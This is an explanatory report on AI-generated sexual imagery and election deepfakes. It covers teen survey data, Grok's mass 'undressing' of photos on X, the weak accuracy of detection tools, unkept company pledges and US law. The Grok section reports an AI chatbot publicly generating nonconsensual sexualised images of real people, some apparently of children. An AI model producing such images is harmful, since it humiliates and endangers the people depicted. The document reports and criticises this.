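The most detailed recent figures come from *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a report by an American charity that studies children's use of technology. The charity surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, before the surge of Grok images. When asked "Have you ever seen sexual content that you believed was AI-generated?", 44% said yes. Eight percent said they had created "AI-generated nudes or sexual content" themselves (11% of boys and 4% of girls).

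The charity's definition included suggestive pictures of clothed people, fictional characters and images that teenagers had made of themselves, so not all of the 8% made fake nudes of classmates. The 44% had seen something they believed was AI-generated, and some may have been wrong.

Among the teenagers who had seen such content, 24% had seen some that depicted themselves or someone they knew, and 11% had seen some that depicted themselves. These narrower results, about 11% and 5% of the whole sample, are closer to Verma's subject. The 5% is close to Thorn's figure for victims, although it includes some teenagers who made the images of themselves.

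Common Sense Media's findings also give some idea of how much Oh's figures leave out. Among teenagers who had shared AI-generated sexual content or knew someone who had, 48% said it was shared in private group chats and 45% said it was shared through direct messages.

In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, Fowler reports that Supreet Mann, who led the research, thinks the true numbers may be higher because teenagers may not want to admit what they have done. Fowler, a former Washington Post columnist who now works for Common Sense Media, also describes a girl in Iowa who was one of roughly 50 classmates whom boys had targeted with an "undressing" website. The boys' glances in the hallways disturbed her so much that she began attending school online.

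### Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Anyone could reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok would publicly post the altered version. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

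One target was Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. A stranger used Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another used it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She reported the images to X and got no answer, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

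Conger and colleagues (for The New York Times), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and Oh separately estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Oh studied a single day's output.

| Who counted | What they examined | Share sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by AI models with some manual checks | At least 41%, counting women only |
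| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 65%, counting men, women and children |
| Oh | Images posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | 85% |

The first two estimates imply totals of 1.8 million and just over 3 million images. CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not examine the original photographs or requests, or establish whether the person had consented, as Particle.news noted in *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total is therefore not a count of nonconsensual intimate imagery, though Grok undoubtedly made a great deal of it, as the many complaints from victims show.

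CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children needs similar care, because the group scaled it up from only 101 in its sample. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, though even the low end would be appalling for 11 days on one website. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, changes the estimate to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, which is firmer than the sample allows. Some of the images may also not meet the legal definition, because CCDH counted children in swimwear.

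Oh's figures allow a rough comparison with 2023. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" Grok images an hour, while the other five leading sites averaged 79. At that rate, Grok would have matched the 415,000 pictures in Verma's story in less than three days. The 2023 figure was for fake nudes, while many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis, but the gap is so wide that the scale must have increased.

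Grok also changed who supplied the fakes. Verma had described mainstream companies that mostly blocked sexual images and small developers who adapted open models to make them. In 2026 Grok, a large company's product, made the pictures and published them on that company's own network, often beneath the victim's original post, where she and her followers could see them at once.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later barred its public Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing, but users could still make sexual images privately through Grok's app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI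 Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

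## Can detection tools, company rules and laws restrain deepfakes?

Detection tools, company rules and laws each restrain some deepfakes, but none does so reliably. Detection tools miss many fakes and flag some genuine pictures as fake. Technology companies promised in 2024 to act against deceptive AI content, but audits have since found that platforms often fail to label it. Since May 2025, US federal law has banned publishing fake sexual images of real people without their consent. State laws against election deepfakes have had mixed results in court and little visible effect on campaigns.

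### Detection tools

In August 2024, The Washington Post examined detection tools in a story that a library catalogue credits to Schaul, Verma and Zakrzewski (2024). In the opening paragraphs, which LeadingAge Ohio reprinted, the reporters wrote that sellers had marketed the tools as a "silver bullet" although the science was in its early stages. Social networks were already using the tools to label fakes.

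The reporters cited a study that found many of the tools easy to fool. The study, *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* (Reuters Institute, 2024), is an article by two staff members of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. In February 2024 they ran well-known fakes through a sample of free or cheap tools, then altered the fakes and tried again. They gave no overall error rate, so their examples show that simple tricks can fool the tools, but not how often the tools fail in everyday use.

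Developers train a detection tool on items they have labelled real or fake, adjusting it until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The scores may depend on patterns such as the faint regularities that an image generator leaves in the pixels. The developers then set a threshold, and the tool reports anything scoring above it as fake. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are genuine items reported as fake.

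These patterns are easy to damage. Social networks usually compress uploaded files, which discards fine detail, including some of the traces that detection tools rely on. Cropping and resizing can have the same effect. One tool correctly labelled a picture of an explosion at the Pentagon as fake, but labelled an enlarged section of it as real. The downloaded file of the fake Biden robocall scored 74% likely to be fake, but the testers' own recording of it was rated "highly likely real".

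Detection tools can miss AI edits to part of a real photograph, because most of the picture is still genuine. The WITNESS testers used an image generator to replace a car with a tank in a photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a detection tool rated the result as unlikely to be AI-generated.

Tools also do worse on fakes from generators missing from their training data, because different generators leave different traces. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, researchers tested 23 versions of freely available detectors and found average accuracy of 18% to 30% on pictures from newer commercial generators. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, told the Columbia Journalism Review that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks new kinds of fakes.

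Political deepfakes on social media combine all these difficulties. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors from universities, government programmes and companies on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated online, some of them genuine. The best commercial tool was right about 94% of the images. On video, the best of the three commercial tools scored 77%, which is lower than the roughly 82% it would have scored by labelling every video fake. Another, Hive Moderation, labelled 66% of the fake videos as real.

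Detection tools still gave uneven results in 2026. Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reported on more than 1,000 scans that The New York Times ran with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many caught a simple AI picture of two people laughing, although ChatGPT failed to recognise the picture it had just made. They did worse on complicated scenes, and most missed the White House's changes to a photograph of an arrested woman. Seven could check audio, and the best two identified fake voices even after heavy alteration. The tools did better on real images than on fakes, but the newspaper published no overall error rate.

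NewsGuard, which rates news websites, examined false positives more closely in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). It gave five tools 15 genuine photographs related to the war between the US and Iran. Ten of the 75 verdicts were wrong, a false positive rate of 13%. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 photographs as fake (40%), ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, but they were the worst at detecting photographs that the testers had changed heavily with AI. Sightengine detected five of those 15, while AI or Not detected all of them. A tool with a low false positive rate may therefore miss more fakes.

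ScamAI was tested on only fifteen photographs of one war, so its true error rate on similar pictures could be anywhere between about 16% and 68%. A larger test on video also found too many false positives. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) ran detectors from published research on 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, protests and legislatures. The researchers had set the detectors to flag 5% of real footage, but the detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of these clips.

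Even a much better tool produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are fake and that a tool correctly classifies 95% of both the fake and the genuine items. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine items, so only about one in six flagged items is fake. The same tool would be far more useful to a fact-checker who had already picked out suspicious clips. If half of those clips were fake, 95% of the ones it flagged would be fake.

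False positives add to the liar's dividend by giving people who want to dismiss a real recording what looks like neutral evidence. In 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users replied with a result from Hive that gave the clip a 96.9% chance of being AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real, and a filter or light edit had apparently caused the error. The opening of the Post's detection story mentions Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that AI had produced pictures of a Kamala Harris rally. A similar result from a detection tool would have made that claim look stronger.

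Chatbots are no better at detecting fakes. In October 2026 Ahmed reported that most popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that journalists should combine a tool's result with checks on a picture's source and publication history, which is sound advice for all of these products.

### Company rules

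In April 2024, Verma and Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that 20 technology companies had jointly pledged at the Munich Security Conference that February to "detect and remove" harmful AI election content, with no penalty for breaking the pledge. The companies had actually promised less than that. The eight commitments in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* include "seeking to detect" such content and "seeking to appropriately address" it. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported that the companies had agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions".

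The Post's story also described OpenAI failing to enforce its own rule. The company prohibited campaigns from using its technology, but a political fundraising group backed by Silicon Valley insiders had used the software behind ChatGPT to launch a chatbot of Dean Phillips, the Democrat running against Biden. OpenAI banned the chatbot only after the Post reported on it. This one case doesn't show how many other violations OpenAI missed.

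The number of signatories later grew to 27. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported about their progress. Eighty-five percent gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024, but fewer than half answered the Brennan Center or reported on the accord's own website. Across these three channels, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. That figure is based on the companies' own statements, which the researchers could not verify.

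The pledge was for one year. As it ended, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) criticised its lack of concrete benchmarks. In March 2026, Warner (2026) wrote to technology companies again, asking for new commitments before the midterms. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that by June several large companies had published election plans, but xAI had no clear election policy.

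OpenAI also seems to have loosened the rule that the Phillips chatbot broke. Its 2026 election statement prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" and suggests other campaign uses are acceptable, although its formal policy still bans political campaigning outright. A chatbot that talks to thousands of voters on a candidate's behalf would probably violate both.

Labelling depends on signals that AI companies add to their output. Content Credentials attach a record of origin to a file, while a watermark such as Google's SynthID hides a signal in the picture or sound. A social network can read either and show users a label. But a determined person can strip the signals, many freely downloadable generators never add them, and platforms often ignore or discard them. According to the AI Incident Database, when The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to several platforms, none kept the Content Credentials.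 Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that users had to click to see.

In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026 Indicator tested more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and again found inconsistent labelling. These items should have been easy to label, because the three companies had promised to tag what their tools produced. Platforms probably do worse with fakes whose makers try to hide their origin.

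Companies' controls on what people can make have not improved much either. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators in October 2026 and found that only one company had made real safety improvements since the spring. X had signed the Munich pledge, but the pledge covered only elections, so it did not apply to the sexualised images that Grok posted on X.

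### The law on fake sexual images

When Verma wrote about fake nudes in November 2023, no federal law specifically covered deepfake pornography. Prosecutors could use child pornography law against some realistic fakes of minors, but adult victims had to rely on a few state laws. Congress filled much of this gap with the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real images. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

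The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for a separate duty to remove images. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise companies that don't comply. The duty has applied for less than seven months, too short a time to judge how well it works.

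The act doesn't cover much of what Verma and his colleagues reported. An image must show nudity or sexual conduct to count as intimate, so the fake bikini photograph of Rumeen Farhana would not have qualified, and neither would many of Grok's pictures. The act punishes publishing images rather than making them, so it doesn't directly ban nudify apps. A victim also has to know an image exists before she can ask for its removal, and that is hard to find out when classmates share it in a private chat.

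Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object mainly to the act's removal duty. The act can penalize a platform for leaving up an unlawful image but protects it for removing a lawful one in good faith. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious company may take down whatever someone reports, including journalism, satire or legal pornography. Unlike US copyright law, the act gives people no formal way to contest a removal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, backed the criminal ban but opposed the removal duty for similar reasons. Trump added to these fears in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself.

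Supporters reply that only the person in the image, or someone acting for them, can request removal, and that the request must include a signature and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. They add that copies can spread within hours, so a slow procedure would help victims little. Speed does matter, but a platform can't tell from a signed form whether the statement is true, so the risk of wrongful removal remains.

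### The law on election deepfakes

About ten states had laws against election deepfakes when Verma and Zakrzewski wrote their April 2024 story. Wisconsin had just introduced fines for failing to disclose AI in political advertisements, and Michigan punished people who knowingly circulated a deepfake within 90 days of an election. The penalties went up to $1,000 or 90 days in jail. The reporters doubted that these would deter anyone, or that officials could confirm quickly enough that a clip was fake. By the end of 2025, 26 states had such laws, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026).

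California's laws met the strongest resistance in court. In September 2024 the state enacted one law restricting materially deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned Harris voice, sued the state, as did X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck down both in August 2025. He ruled that the first violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

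In January 2025 federal judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, which Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, had challenged. She found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that Franson had waited too long to seek urgent relief. She did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, and X brought its own challenge that April.

Political speech is hard to regulate because American courts give it their strongest protection, which covers many false statements. A state that restricts speech because of its content must usually show a compelling reason and use the narrowest means. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because other people could expose the lie. A candidate can also deny a deepfake, but the denial may come too late if the fake appears the night before a vote. A ban also requires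 officials to decide which attacks on politicians are deceptive and which are satire, and those officials may have a political stake in the decision.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery can do harm even when it deceives no one. A label or a public denial may correct a false belief about a candidate, but it won't spare a schoolgirl the humiliation of classmates sharing a fake nude of her. Such an image also adds little to public debate. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. However, that case concerned real images, and the court's reasoning about privacy may not fully apply to fakes, which reveal nothing true about the victim's body.

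The state election laws that remain in force have had little measurable effect. Gueorguieva and her co-authors examined websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found no overall link between a state's law and the amount of AI content its candidates used. Candidates for federal office used slightly less in states with a law, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the law was the cause.

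They also checked 505 images on X that their detection tool had identified as AI-generated, and none carried a disclosure. Many may not have legally needed one, because most of the laws cover only deceptive content and the images may have been harmless. Some may not have been AI-generated. In the researchers' trial, the tool wrongly flagged about 10% of images that an earlier study had classed as real, while it flagged only 6% of the campaign images. False positives could therefore make up a large share of the images it flagged, as in the illustration above.

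Congress did not pass Amy Klobuchar's proposed ban on deceptive fakes of federal candidates before the 2024 election. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed a milder rule that would require a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.
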